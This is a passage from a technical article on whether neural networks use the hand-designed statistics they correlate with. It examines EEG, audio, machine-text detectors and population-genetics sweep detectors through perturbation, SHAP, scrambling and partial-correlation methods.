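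*Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG* (Völker, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2017) applied the perturbation map to networks that detect when a person has noticed or made an error. In one task, 31 people pressed a button for the middle letter of a row under time pressure. In the other, four people steered a computer menu with their thoughts. For both tasks, the networks responded most to voltage changes near the middle of the scalp 300 to 500 milliseconds after the error. The frequency maps differed much more. In the button task, extra slow-wave activity towards the front of the head raised the output for "error", while in the menu task the clearest slow-wave effect was negative and lay over the right motor area. Networks trained on one task did no better than guessing on the other, with accuracies of 42 to 49%. The team suggests that the difference in learned features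 may explain this. The results fit this explanation, but the brain signals may also differ too much between the tasks for any network to transfer.

### Where in the network band power appears

A perturbation can also show which layer first responds to band power. *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball, 2017) perturbed the EEG of 14 people and measured the change in hidden filters instead of the output. The earlier procedure added equal noise to all frequencies, which disturbed fast brain waves proportionally more because they are much smaller than slow ones. To correct this, Hartmann and colleagues multiplied each amplitude by a random factor close to 1. Comparisons between bands in the original perturbation map depend on this choice between equal and proportional changes.

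In a separate test, they shifted the phase of one frequency at a time by the same amount at all electrodes and measured how much each filter's activity over time changed. Filters in the first layer responded strongly to phase and hardly at all to amplitude, while those in later layers did the reverse. Sensitivity to phase disappeared in the second layer for high gamma (50–100 Hz), the third for beta and the fourth for alpha, and sensitivity to amplitude levelled off in the same layers. In four of the 14 people, this switch happened one layer earlier for alpha.

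This suggests how the network computes band power. A filter that responds to the peaks of a wave is sensitive to the wave's timing. If a later filter combines its output with those of filters that respond at other points of the wave, the result depends on the wave's size but much less on its timing. Slower waves need a longer stretch of signal for this, since one cycle lasts 12.5 milliseconds at 80 Hz and 100 milliseconds at 10 Hz. Deeper layers cover longer stretches, so it makes sense that fast bands appear in earlier layers.

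For the same reason, part of this order may come from the network's design rather than from training. Hartmann and colleagues report no untrained network for comparison. They correlate changes to the input with changes in hidden units, which shows that the units respond to band power. The evidence that the network's answer depends on band power comes from the earlier perturbation map.

### Reconstructing band power

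Correlations with single filters can miss a statistic that the network represents across many filters, so *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* also used linear regression to predict band power from all the filters together. The data came from people imagining movements, and the researchers divided the range from 8 to 32 Hz into five bands. They evaluated the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variance in band power that the regression accounts for.

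At electrode C3, over the left motor area, $R^2$ was about 0.8 for 10–12 Hz but below 0.6 for 8–10 Hz. At Cz, on the top of the head, the lower band was easier to reconstruct. A high $R^2$ shows only that the network encodes a band, so the researchers go beyond the evidence when they suggest that such differences could help identify which bands matter for recognising imagined movement. The study did not test whether changing the band power or removing it from the network changed the answers.

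It also reports no $R^2$ for untrained networks. This baseline matters because filters with random weights still pass on much of the signal's strength, and a regression that can combine 40 of them may recover band power quite well. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested six large networks pretrained on EEG recordings. A simple classifier used the output of one layer of each network to predict, for example, the stage of sleep or the person's emotion. For half of the networks, a copy with random weights did at least as well as the pretrained one on sleep and emotion. On emotion and imagined movement, none of the six beat a classifier that received only the power in five frequency bands.

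*Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* also shows that a reconstruction may reveal little about how a network works. Some of its networks processed time and electrodes in separate steps, and others processed both at once. The two designs had practically the same accuracy and the same $R^2$ for almost every band and electrode. Yet when the researchers compared which trials produced similar activity, the designs differed considerably on one of the two data sets. Networks can therefore encode the same statistics equally well but organise them differently.

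*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for finding encoded statistics. It fits a separate regression for each hand-designed EEG statistic and each layer, picks the best layer on one set of recordings and measures $R^2$ on another. A statistic counts as encoded only if the regression passes a threshold fixed in advance and also does clearly better than regressions on shuffled values or random numbers. These controls rule out regressions that only fit noise, but a statistic could still pass if an untrained network also encodes it. Only statistics that pass go on to a second stage, which tests whether the network uses them by erasing them from its activity.

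Choosing the layer on separate recordings also avoids biasing its score upward. When Jeon and colleagues instead picked the layer that scored best on the test data, the best layer's score rose by 0.034 on average. In nine of 36 cases, this changed whether an inner layer or the network's last layer looked better.

### Loudness in networks that hear music

The evidence for sound is thinner. In *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2019) used recordings of people playing musical instruments to correlate the outputs of hidden units in three networks with loudness and with onset rate, the number of notes that start per second. The strongest correlation they highlight is 0.76, between loudness and the output of one unit in a 4,096-unit layer of VGGish, a network that others had trained on a large general collection of sounds.

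Picking the best of 4,096 units inflates the correlation, but probably not enough to explain it. With 100 recordings and no real relationship, the largest of 4,096 independent correlations would typically be a little under 0.4. A more serious concern is that many units would follow loudness to some extent even with random weights. The network reads a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency over time, and a louder recording has higher values nearly everywhere. The researchers did not compare the trained unit with untrained ones, or adjust the volume to see whether the network's answer changed.

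The choice of measure also affected which units they found. In the smaller layer that VGGish uses to summarise a recording, the researchers matched loudness with unit 59 and onset rate with unit 127 when they used correlation. When they used the distance between the two normalised lists of values, they matched loudness with unit 117 and onset rate with unit 56. Several units can carry the same information, so these results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to call any one unit "the loudness unit".

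For early layers, where activity still has the form of an image, the team used a computer vision method that finds matching details in two pictures. Some first-layer images from VGGish resembled the harmonic or percussive part of the sound, but the second layer had no strong match. The researchers present this as a way to find similarities between learned and hand-designed features. The results support that modest claim, but they do not show what the networks use to recognise an instrument.

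### What salient moments of speech sound like

*Beyond Saliency* (Nasr, Ren and Johnson, 2025) uses attribution scores to study networks that recognise emotion in speech. Its main data set contains 7,442 short recordings of 91 actors speaking sentences in one of six emotional tones. The network labelled 63% of the recordings correctly. The researchers scored each part of the spectrogram in two ways. One method masks a patch and measures how far the probability of the class falls, and the other is a variant of relevance propagation. They then summed the scores within 0.15-second windows, kept the five highest-scoring windows of each recording and measured their loudness, pitch and four other vocal cues.

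This gives a named description of the highlighted moments, but it is not one of the three correlations. The researchers compared averages:

$$\Delta = \text{mean in the salient windows} - \text{mean in the whole recording}.$$

The comparison is still close to a correlation across positions. If we mark each salient window of a recording 1 and every other window 0, the correlation between these marks and loudness has the same sign as $\Delta$.

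With relevance propagation, the salient windows of correctly recognised angry speech had a mean loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness), against 0.19 for sad speech. Angry actors are louder throughout, so this gap is not strong evidence that the network uses loudness. The salient windows were louder than the whole recording by 0.43 sones for angry speech and 0.03 for sad speech. If these figures cover the same recordings, the whole recordings averaged about 1.60 and 0.16 sones, so the ratio between angry and sad speech is roughly ten to one with or without the attribution scores. The scores do show that the salient windows of angry speech were about a quarter louder than the whole recordings.

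Results for the other cues were mixed. The researchers expected higher values in the salient windows for strong emotions such as anger. For happy speech, pitch was 6.79 semitones higher there than in the whole recording, as expected, but for angry speech it was 2.55 semitones lower. Clarity of tone, which should also be high in anger, was lower too, and variation in amplitude did not differ. The researchers say that the differences generally fit expectations, which is fair for loudness but overstates the fit for anger as a whole.

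Salient windows in sad speech had a mean pitch of 3.8 semitones above 27.5 Hz, or about 34 Hz, which is far below a normal speaking voice. Windows without a measurable pitch, such as silence or hissing consonants, were probably averaged in as zeros. A low mean may therefore reflect less voiced sound rather than a deeper voice.

Nasr and colleagues also examined recordings that the network misclassified. In these, the salient windows of angry and sad speech were about equally loud, at 0.45 and 0.43 sones. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations become less plausible when the network errs. A simpler reading is that the network tends to misclassify quiet angry speech and loud sad speech. That would suggest that loudness matters to the network, but comparing the loudness of whole recordings it labelled correctly and incorrectly could show the same thing without attribution scores.

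### Size and direction in a text detector

Detectors of machine-written text are easier to interpret when their inputs are hand-designed statistics, because each statistic then has its own attribution score. Skurla and colleagues built such a detector from about 190 linguistic statistics for English and 335 for Spanish, including 26 stylistic ones that they added to an earlier system. The detector is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. One version classifies a text as written by a person or a machine, and the other predicts which of six language models wrote it.

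For each statistic, they computed the mean absolute SHAP value, which measures the size of its effect. They also computed the correlation between the statistic's value and its signed SHAP value. This attribution–statistic correlation gives only the direction of the effect. The table shows some of the results. The adjusted type-token ratio corrects for text length.

| Statistic | Scores explain | Mean absolute SHAP | Correlation of value and SHAP |
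|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted type-token ratio | "machine" | 0.031 | 0.48 |
| Reading grade level | "machine" | 0.016 | 0.77 |
| Reading ease | "machine" | 0.011 | −0.79 |
| Adjusted type-token ratio | language models A–C | 0.027 | 0.70 |
| Adjusted type-token ratio | language models D–F | 0.026 | −0.82 |

Ranking the statistics for "machine" by correlation would put the type-token ratio last, although it has the largest effect. Its correlation is lower because the effect is less linear or depends more on other statistics. The direction of the effect also depends on the task. A varied vocabulary counts towards models A to C, from the BLOOM family, and against models D to F, from OpenAI.

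The two readability statistics amount to one finding. Both formulas combine words per sentence with syllables per word, and a text with a high grade level has a low reading ease. The forest can use either one, so the attribution is split between them. Their mean scores add up to 0.027, almost as much as the type-token ratio's.

Skurla and colleagues checked the SHAP results by removing one group of statistics at a time, retraining the forest and measuring its macro F1, a score that averages over the classes and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Removing the lexical diversity group, which includes the type-token ratio, lowered macro F1 by 0.038 on average, far more than removing any other group. This agrees with the SHAP results. The two methods agree less well on readability, whose removal lowered macro F1 by only 0.003. The retrained forest still had sentence length and word length as inputs,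 and these can replace most of the information in the readability formulas. Similarly, removing the sentence-structure group made no difference on average, but the readability scores still contained information about sentence length. Testing whether the forest relies on sentence length would require removing both groups at once.

Another reason for caution about the first three rows of the table is that the forest scored only 0.43 at telling people from machines on the English test texts, while random guessing would score about 0.5. These texts came from different kinds of writing than the training texts. The SHAP values still describe what pushes the forest towards "machine", but we can learn little about machine-written text from a rule that fails this badly. Losses from removing a group are also hard to interpret when the full detector does no better than chance. The results for the six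 language models are more reliable, with scores of 0.42 in English and 0.45 in Spanish, compared with about 0.17 for guessing.

The results changed when the forest also received the output of a neural network that measures how predictable each word is. In telling human from machine text, one of this network's probabilities had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.145, and its values had a correlation of 0.99 with their SHAP values. The type-token ratio ranked second, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.018. Shuffling the network's probabilities between texts, without retraining, lowered macro F1 by an average of 0.299 across all tasks. Shuffling lexical diversity lowered it by 0.035, and shuffling the other added groups had almost no effect.

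SHAP and shuffling again rank the features in the same order but differ on their relative importance. When the task was to distinguish human from machine text, shuffling the probabilities lowered F1 by about 0.375, while shuffling the whole lexical diversity group lowered it by only 0.008. SHAP counts every change in the output, whereas F1 changes only when a text switches label, so a statistic that shifts many outputs slightly can have a high SHAP score but little effect on F1. The explanation is also incomplete because its most important feature is the output of another neural network, and it doesn't show which properties of the text produced that output.

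### The same statistics, different detectors

Even a result that is easy to interpret applies only to the detector it came from. Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to compare detectors they had trained on two collections of texts. The diversity of parts of speech had the largest effect in the first collection, while the leading statistics in the second were the number of paragraphs and how much a standard program could compress the text. They did not correlate the SHAP scores with the statistics, so they based their conclusion on the size of the scores and on how well the detectors transferred. The F1 score of one detector trained on the first collection fell from 96.9 to 67.2 (out of 100) on the second.

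A closer analysis of a detector trained on the second collection used 10,000 test texts. The detector wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts as machine-written. The median number of paragraphs was 17 for the human texts it classified correctly, but 1 for both the human texts it misclassified and the machine texts it correctly detected. The detector seems to have learned to classify single-paragraph texts as machine-written.

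This detector almost certainly uses the paragraph count, which is a direct input and has a large SHAP value. It is less clear how many of the errors the paragraph count causes, because the misclassified human texts were also much shorter, with a mean of 221 words against 421. Adding paragraph breaks to the misclassified texts would separate the effect of paragraph count from that of length, because the number of words would stay the same.

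## Did two population-genetics networks use the statistics they correlated with?

When a mutation helps its carriers survive or have more children, it can spread quickly through a population. The surrounding stretch of chromosome spreads with it, and other versions of that stretch become rare or disappear. Geneticists call this a *selective sweep*, and they search genomes for traces of sweeps to learn which genes mattered in the past. One well-known sweep in Europeans involves the gene for digesting milk sugar.

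For decades, geneticists have used theory to design statistics that detect sweeps, and more recently they have trained networks to find sweeps in raw sequences. The statistics are good candidates for what such a network might use. Two teams used correlations to work out what their networks had learned. Tran, Castellano and Gutenkunst (2025), in *Interpreting Supervised Machine Learning Inferences in Population Genomics Using Haplotype Matrix Permutations*, then scrambled the inputs of both types of network to see which features they needed. For the first network, ImaGene, the results agreed well with the correlations. For the second, disc-pg-gan, the correlations had suggested that the network used three kinds of statistic, but it was almost as accurate after scrambling destroyed all three.

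### Haplotype matrices and their statistics

Both networks read a *haplotype matrix*. Each row is a haplotype, the sequence on one copy of a chromosome, so each person contributes two rows. Each column is a *segregating site*, a position where the sampled haplotypes differ. An entry is 0 for the more common variant at that site and 1 for the rarer one, the *minor allele*. Here is a small example with six haplotypes and four sites:

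$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Five statistics matter in what follows.

- The *number of segregating sites*, $S$, is the number of columns, here 4. A sweep lowers it by removing variation.
- The *allele-frequency spectrum* counts the sites at which one haplotype carries the minor allele, the sites at which two do, and so on. Here there are two sites of each kind. A sweep leaves an excess of rare variants.
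- *Heterozygosity*, $\pi$, is the average number of sites at which two haplotypes differ. The 15 pairs of rows differ at 26 sites in total, so $\pi = 26/15 \approx 1.73$. A sweep lowers it.
- *Linkage disequilibrium* is the association between sites. A common measure is $r^2$, the squared correlation between two columns. It is 1 for the first two sites, which are identical, and 0.1 for the first and third. Sweeps tend to raise it.
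- *Garud's H1* is the sum of the squared haplotype frequencies, here $(3/6)^2 + (2/6)^2 + (1/6)^2 \approx 0.39$. A sweep raises it by making one haplotype very common.

The first three depend only on how many minor alleles each column contains. H1 and linkage disequilibrium also depend on which minor alleles occur in the same row, so one can destroy them without changing the first three.

### ImaGene and the most common haplotype

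Torada, Lorenzon and colleagues (2019), in *ImaGene*, trained their network on simulated genomes because nobody knows for certain which real regions have been under selection. Each simulated region was 80,000 DNA letters long and came from 128 chromosomes. Their program sorts the rows of each matrix so that the most common haplotype comes first, then resizes the matrix to a 128-by-128-pixel image. Sorting the rows improved accuracy, particularly when selection was weak. Sorting the columns by frequency as well, which destroys their order along the chromosome, made little further difference.

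Cecil and Sugden trained a version of ImaGene to separate sweeps from *neutral* regions, which have no selection. They averaged its SHAP maps over 1,000 images of each class and found the largest values near the top, where the most common haplotype is. The network's output also had a high rank correlation with H1. When they converted both to yes-or-no decisions, the decisions agreed on 97% of the simulated regions.

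The 97% agreement is weak evidence that ImaGene and H1 rely on similar information, because both were usually right. In these simulations, ImaGene was right 97.60% of the time and H1 98.15%, so they had to agree on at least 95.75% of regions even if they never made the same mistake. The same study provides better evidence from simulations with a more realistic human history, where agreement was 89%. Under the stronger selection that Cecil and Sugden simulated, accuracy there was 84.8% for ImaGene and 89.15% for H1, so unrelated errors would have led to agreement on only about 77% of regions. The network and H1 therefore tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests that they rely on similar information.

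To see how a network could compute something like H1, Cecil and Sugden removed parts of ImaGene until accuracy suffered. The smallest network that still worked well, which they call mini-CNN, has a single filter, two rows high and one column wide. Its accuracy was 97.30%, almost the same as ImaGene's. The filter compares each row with the one below it, site by site, and the network takes a weighted sum of the differences. The weights near the top are strongly negative, so differences between the top rows count against a sweep. If one haplotype is very common, its identical copies fill the top rows, so the filter finds no differences there.

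This is close to what H1 measures. If the most common haplotype has frequency 0.8, it contributes 0.64 to H1, and the other haplotypes together add at most 0.04. A filter that compared neighbouring sites in the same row did significantly worse, so the direction of the comparison matters. Removing the step that sets negative differences to zero also significantly reduced accuracy, by 18.4 percentage points.

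As with the EEG activity maps, the high correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because H1 is highly informative in these simulations. H1's accuracy shows that a classifier can do well on this task using H1 alone. Mini-CNN also shows only what is sufficient for the task, because it is a separate network trained on the same labels. The SHAP maps are evidence about ImaGene itself, because they show that it responds to the rows that contribute most to H1. Together, these findings make a good case that ImaGene relies on the frequency of the most common haplotypes, although Cecil and Sugden did not test this by changing the haplotypes.

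### How preprocessing changed the learned feature

The same network can learn something quite different if researchers prepare the matrices another way. ImaGene needs inputs of equal width, but simulated regions vary in their number of segregating sites. Resizing stretches or squeezes every matrix to 128 columns, which hides the original number of sites. Another common solution, *zero-padding*, adds columns of zeros at the sides until every matrix is as wide as the widest. Sweeps leave fewer segregating sites, so their matrices get more padding.

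When Cecil and Sugden retrained both networks on padded matrices, the important area moved from the top of the image to its left and right edges. Mini-CNN treated variation in some columns near the edges as evidence against a sweep. Those columns contain variation only if the original matrix was wide enough to reach them, so the network was in effect measuring $S$. The SHAP maps of ImaGene showed the same shift, and the outputs of both networks had moderate to high correlations with $S$.

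Padding also made the networks more accurate than H1, especially for weak selection. This advantage may not carry over to real genomes. The simulations used the same mutation rate everywhere, so a low $S$ was a reliable sign of a sweep. Real mutation rates vary along the genome, and a region with a low mutation rate would also have a low $S$. Cecil and Sugden recommend varying the mutation rate in the training simulations if the matrices are padded.

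Row sorting had a similarly large influence. Without it, ImaGene's accuracy fell to about 75%, and the SHAP maps no longer showed a recognisable pattern. Mini-CNN performed worse than ImaGene on unsorted matrices, where matching it required four 3×3 filters. Cecil and Sugden suggest that sorting predisposes the network to imitate H1. They also tested a network designed to ignore row order. It was much worse than H1 at finding strong sweeps (75.67% against 98.15%), but in the realistic simulations it was better at finding weak ones, for instance 61.35% against 54.25% for a West African population. H1 may therefore miss some useful information in the matrices.

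A correlation profile thus depends on a network's preprocessing as well as on the network itself. If ImaGene correlates with H1, a copy trained on padded matrices may not, even if both were trained on the same simulated genomes.

### The disc-pg-gan profile

Riley and colleagues built their network differently. They started with a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two programs trained against each other. The generator simulates neutral DNA and adjusts the assumed history of the population until the results resemble real data. The discriminator, a neural network, learns to tell real regions from simulated ones. Only the real genomes contain sweeps, so a region that the discriminator confidently labels as real may have been under selection. The researchers then trained the discriminator further on a few thousand simulated regions, some with selection and some without, to produce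 disc-pg-gan.

Each input has exactly 36 consecutive segregating sites, plus the distances between neighbouring sites. Each of the network's filters covers five sites in a single row. The network then sums the filter results over all rows, so the order of the haplotypes does not matter.

The team correlated the 128 units of the last hidden layer with 61 statistics:

- nine entries of the allele-frequency spectrum, starting with the rarest variants
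- the 35 distances between neighbouring sites
- 15 measures of linkage disequilibrium
- $\pi$
- the number of distinct haplotypes.

The largest correlations were around 0.4 and −0.4, so no statistic accounted for much more than 16% of the variance in any unit. Rare variants, linkage disequilibrium and $\pi$ often had the highest correlations. In some of the networks, the distances between sites also seemed to matter.

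Correlations with the final output were higher. When selection gave carriers an advantage of more than 1%, the output correlated strongly with $\pi$ and with the number of sites where only one haplotype has the minor allele. It also correlated with linkage disequilibrium, negatively for sites close together and positively for sites farther apart. Riley and colleagues use the profile to see which known statistics the network may have learned to compute. They do not test whether its answers depend on those statistics.

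Several explanations fit this profile, because a sweep changes all these statistics together and a network that uses only one of them will tend to correlate with the rest. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, measured how much such statistics overlap. They simulated sweeps and used 17 statistics to predict the time since the mutation first appeared. Adding a statistic to the other 16 removed less than 7% of the remaining error in most cases, although the statistics had been designed to capture different traces of a sweep.

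Riley and colleagues also trained their networks to detect *balancing selection*, which keeps several variants in a population. One network detected it well, giving a randomly chosen region under selection a higher output than a randomly chosen neutral one 92% of the time. They found no clear pattern of correlations between the output and the statistics, so a network can evidently classify well without its output following any statistic on the list in a simple way. Riley and colleagues suggest that the standard statistics may not be informative for this kind of selection.

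### Scrambling the matrices

Tran and colleagues took a more direct approach. They left the trained networks unchanged, scrambled the matrices in the test data in steps that each destroyed more than the one before, and measured the change in performance.

1. Reorder the columns. This removes information about where along the chromosome the sites are.
2. Reorder the columns, then shuffle the entries within each column. Every site keeps its number of minor alleles, but the haplotypes and the linkage disequilibrium are gone.
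3. Shuffle all entries across the whole matrix. This destroys the allele-frequency spectrum as well.
4. Gather all minor alleles into one block, leaving any padding in place. Almost every column then contains a single variant.
5. Gather them in such a way that the rest of the matrix blends into the padding, which also hides the original number of sites.

The table shows these steps applied to the small matrix above, along with the results for the two networks. The numbers for steps 2 and 3 each come from one possible shuffle. The last two steps had the same effect on both networks, so they share a row.

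| Matrix | H1 | $r^2$ of first two columns | $\pi$ | Minor alleles in total | ImaGene | disc-pg-gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 1 | 1.73 | 6 | accurate | accurate |
| Columns reordered | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.73 | 6 | no change | no change |
| Also shuffled within columns | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.73 | 6 | all "neutral" | no change |
| All entries shuffled | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 6 | all "neutral" | no change |
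| Minor alleles gathered | 1 | undefined | 0 | 6 | all "strong selection" | slightly worse |

The version of ImaGene in this test classified regions as neutral, moderately selected or strongly selected. Its results fit Cecil and Sugden's account in detail. Shuffling within columns breaks up the common haplotypes and lowers H1, and the network classified every region as neutral. Gathering the minor alleles makes almost all rows identical, which raises H1 to nearly 1, and the network classified every region as strongly selected. A network that follows H1 should make exactly these two opposite errors, whereas a loss of accuracy alone could have had many causes.

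The second step leaves $S$, $\pi$ and the allele-frequency spectrum unchanged, so none of these was enough for ImaGene to detect a sweep. But it destroys both haplotypes and linkage disequilibrium, so it can't show which of the two the network depends on. The last steps suggest that it depends on haplotypes, because ImaGene still predicted strong selection when there was hardly any variation left from which to measure linkage disequilibrium. This evidence is weaker, since a matrix with nearly identical rows and hardly any variable columns is unlike anything in the network's training data.

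The same procedure gave a different result for a third network, which estimates past population sizes. Destroying haplotypes had little effect on it, but destroying the allele-frequency spectrum made its estimates substantially worse. Ten separately trained copies showed the same pattern. The shuffling is therefore strong enough to affect a network, even though disc-pg-gan did not change. The third network receives padded matrices, and hiding the edge of the padding further reduced its accuracy for some population sizes, so it had also learned from the padding.

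### Close to the signal

The scrambling results do not support the idea that disc-pg-gan relies on the statistics it correlates with most. Linkage disequilibrium had one of the highest correlations, but the network separated the classes just as well without it. The same is true of the counts of rare variants. Even after the last scrambling steps, the network performed only slightly worse.

The explanation that Tran and colleagues consider likely is the total number of minor alleles in the matrix, which none of the five steps changes. In their test data, this total was often drastically lower in selected regions than in neutral ones. They see this as consistent with the profile, in which $\pi$ had the highest correlation with the hidden units. The two quantities are indeed closely related. If site $j$ has $k_j$ minor alleles among $n$ haplotypes, and $M = \sum_j k_j$ is the total, then

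$$\pi = \frac{2}{n-1}\left(M - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j k_j^2\right).$$

When all minor alleles are rare, the second term in the bracket is small, so $\pi$ is nearly proportional to $M$. For the small matrix, the formula gives $\frac{2}{5}\left(6 - \frac{10}{6}\right) \approx 1.73$, as before.

But $\pi$ itself cannot explain the result. Once the minor alleles fill whole columns, each $k_j$ is either 0 or $n$, so the two terms cancel and $\pi$ is zero. In a real matrix, one column may be only partly filled, but $\pi$ is still tiny and no longer follows $M$. Yet the network still separated the classes. An earlier version of the study, *ConfuseNN* (Tran, Castellano and Gutenkunst, 2025), called the remaining signal "total diversity". The total number of minor alleles is a better description, because the haplotypes hardly differ from each other once the alleles are gathered.

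disc-pg-gan can compute $M$ easily. Its input codes minor alleles as 1 and major alleles as −1, so the entries of a matrix with 36 sites sum to $2M - 36n$. The network already sums over haplotypes, so it needs little more than addition to get $M$. To compute H1, it would have to detect which rows are identical.

The list of 61 statistics did not include $M$, but it did include $\pi$, which varies closely with $M$ in unscrambled data, and several counts of rare variants, which are also related to $M$. The profile therefore covered statistics related to $M$, the likely signal, but could not identify $M$ itself, as in the linear example with the unused comma count. Adding $M$ would probably have produced another high correlation, but the correlation with $\pi$ would have stayed high too.

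The evidence for $M$ is also incomplete, because the difference in totals between selected and neutral regions shows only that $M$ is informative. When Tran and colleagues did the scrambling, they also did not permute the distances between sites, which Riley and colleagues had included as a measure of how densely the sites are packed. A sweep removes variation, so 36 segregating sites tend to cover a longer stretch of chromosome, and the network could have recognised many sweeps from the distances alone. The slight loss at the last steps shows that the matrix has some influence, but not how much. Swapping the distances between selected and neutral regions would show how much the network depends on them.

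If either explanation is right, the training data are part of the cause. Tran and colleagues conclude that the simulated sweeps were probably too easy to detect, so training put little pressure on the network to learn anything more complex. Zong, Friedler and Mathieson (2026) similarly suggest in *Popformer* that networks of this kind may never learn to use haplotypes if lower diversity is enough to solve the training task. Such a network could give false alarms in real populations, because a *bottleneck*, a period in which a population shrinks to a small size, also reduces diversity. When Zong and colleagues tested several networks on simulated bottlenecks, all of them became less accurate as the bottleneck grew more severe.

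### What unchanged accuracy leaves open

Tran and colleagues measured disc-pg-gan's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random selected region gets a higher output than a random neutral one. The AUC depends only on the order of the outputs. Suppose two selected regions have outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, and two neutral regions have 0.3 and 0.2. If shuffling lowers these to 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC stays at 1 even though every output has changed. By the definition of use in this article's first section, the network therefore uses something the shuffling destroyed.

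Such a shift could change which regions count as candidates, because Riley and colleagues average the outputs of several networks and keep regions above a threshold, for which they suggest 0.75. In the example, both selected regions would pass before the shuffling and neither would pass afterwards. The unchanged AUC thus shows that disc-pg-gan can rank simulated regions equally well without haplotypes or linkage disequilibrium, but its outputs may still depend on them. Comparing each region's output before and after the shuffling would settle whether they do, and those outputs were already computed to calculate the AUCs.

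The AUC can also stay almost the same if the network uses two redundant signals and the shuffling destroys only one. Every step preserves the total number of minor alleles, so the procedure cannot show how well disc-pg-gan would do with haplotypes alone. One could test this on selected and neutral regions that have the same total and similar distances between sites. If the network still told them apart, it would have to be using something other than that total and those distances.

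The results may also be different for real genomes. Riley and colleagues compared one of their discriminators with a network of the same design that had skipped the adversarial training and learned only from the simulated sweeps. The two performed about equally well on simulated regions, with AUCs of 0.889 and 0.867, but the discriminator did much better on real regions, with an AUC of 0.785 against 0.626. The labels for the real regions are less certain, because earlier researchers had identified the selected regions using a combination of statistics. Evidently, the network learned something from adversarial training that helps with real data but makes little difference in simulations. Tran and colleagues scrambled only simulated regions, where losing that information would barely affect performance. It could include haplotypes or linkage disequilibrium, and scrambling the real regions too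 would test this.

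## Which statistical controls separate a used statistic from one that varies with it?

When variables change together, as the traces of a selective sweep do, statisticians often subtract what one variable predicts and check whether the other still varies with the outcome. This requires no new inputs and no access to the network beyond its outputs.

### Partial correlation

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a detector of machine-written text responds to commas or only to sentence length. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts the output $f$ from sentence length $s_1$ and keeps the prediction errors, or residuals. A second line predicts the comma count $s_2$ from sentence length. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the *partial correlation* of output and comma count given sentence length. It depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

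$$r_{f2\cdot 1} = \frac{r_{f2} - r_{f1}\, r_{12}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{f1}^2)(1 - r_{12}^2)}}.$$

The earlier detector, which computes $f = s_1 + 0.3\,s_3$, ignores commas, but its output correlates with them at 0.86. The output also correlates with sentence length at 0.96, and sentence length correlates with commas at 0.9. Controlling for sentence length subtracts $0.96 \times 0.9$ from 0.86 in the numerator of the partial correlation. These values are equal before rounding, so the partial correlation is 0. For the type-token ratio $s_3$, which the detector does use, the same control raises the correlation from 0.29 to 1, because only $0.3\,s_3$ remains of the output. A partial correlation of 1 therefore does not imply a large effect.

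Partial correlation also reveals the suppressor that the output correlation did not show. When the detector subtracts word length from sentence length to cancel the effect of legal writing, its output is uncorrelated with word length, but their partial correlation given sentence length is −1. The formula also works for attribution scores, with a region's total score in place of $f$.

### When the control is an imperfect copy

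In the comma example, the analyst controls for exactly the quantity that the detector computes. Suppose instead that the detector's output is its own version of sentence length, $f = s_1$, and that the analyst has only an approximate measure $m$. The *reliability* of $m$ is the share of its variance that comes from $s_1$, and the rest is unrelated error. With a reliability of 0.8, $m$ correlates with $s_1$ at $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$ and with commas at $0.9 \times 0.894 \approx 0.805$. Controlling for $m$ gives

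$$r_{f2\cdot m} = \frac{0.9 - 0.894 \times 0.805}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.648)}} = \frac{0.18}{0.265} \approx 0.68.$$

The detector ignores commas, yet they keep a partial correlation of 0.68 after the analyst controls for measured sentence length. If the analyst controls for commas instead, measured sentence length has a partial correlation of 0.66. The figure for commas is slightly higher because they track the detector's version of sentence length a little better than the analyst's formula does.

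For reliability $\alpha$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two statistics, the spurious partial correlation is $\rho\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha\rho^2)}$. The table gives some values.

| Reliability of the control | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

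Mean sentence length can be calculated without error and still not be a fully reliable measure of what the network computes, because the network was not programmed to divide words by sentences. It may count tokens instead of words, give more weight to the opening of a text, treat line breaks as sentence ends, or stop distinguishing lengths above 40 words. In each case, mean sentence length matches the network's own feature closely but not exactly. An exact match is likely only when the statistic is itself an input to the classifier.

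Social scientists face the same problem with questionnaires. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a spurious partial correlation 92% of the time.

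More data makes this error more likely, because even a small leftover correlation becomes significant in a large sample. With 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 16% of the time. With 30,000 observations, which an analyst can easily get by running a detector on 30,000 texts, the rate is 25%, even though the correlations are only 0.2.

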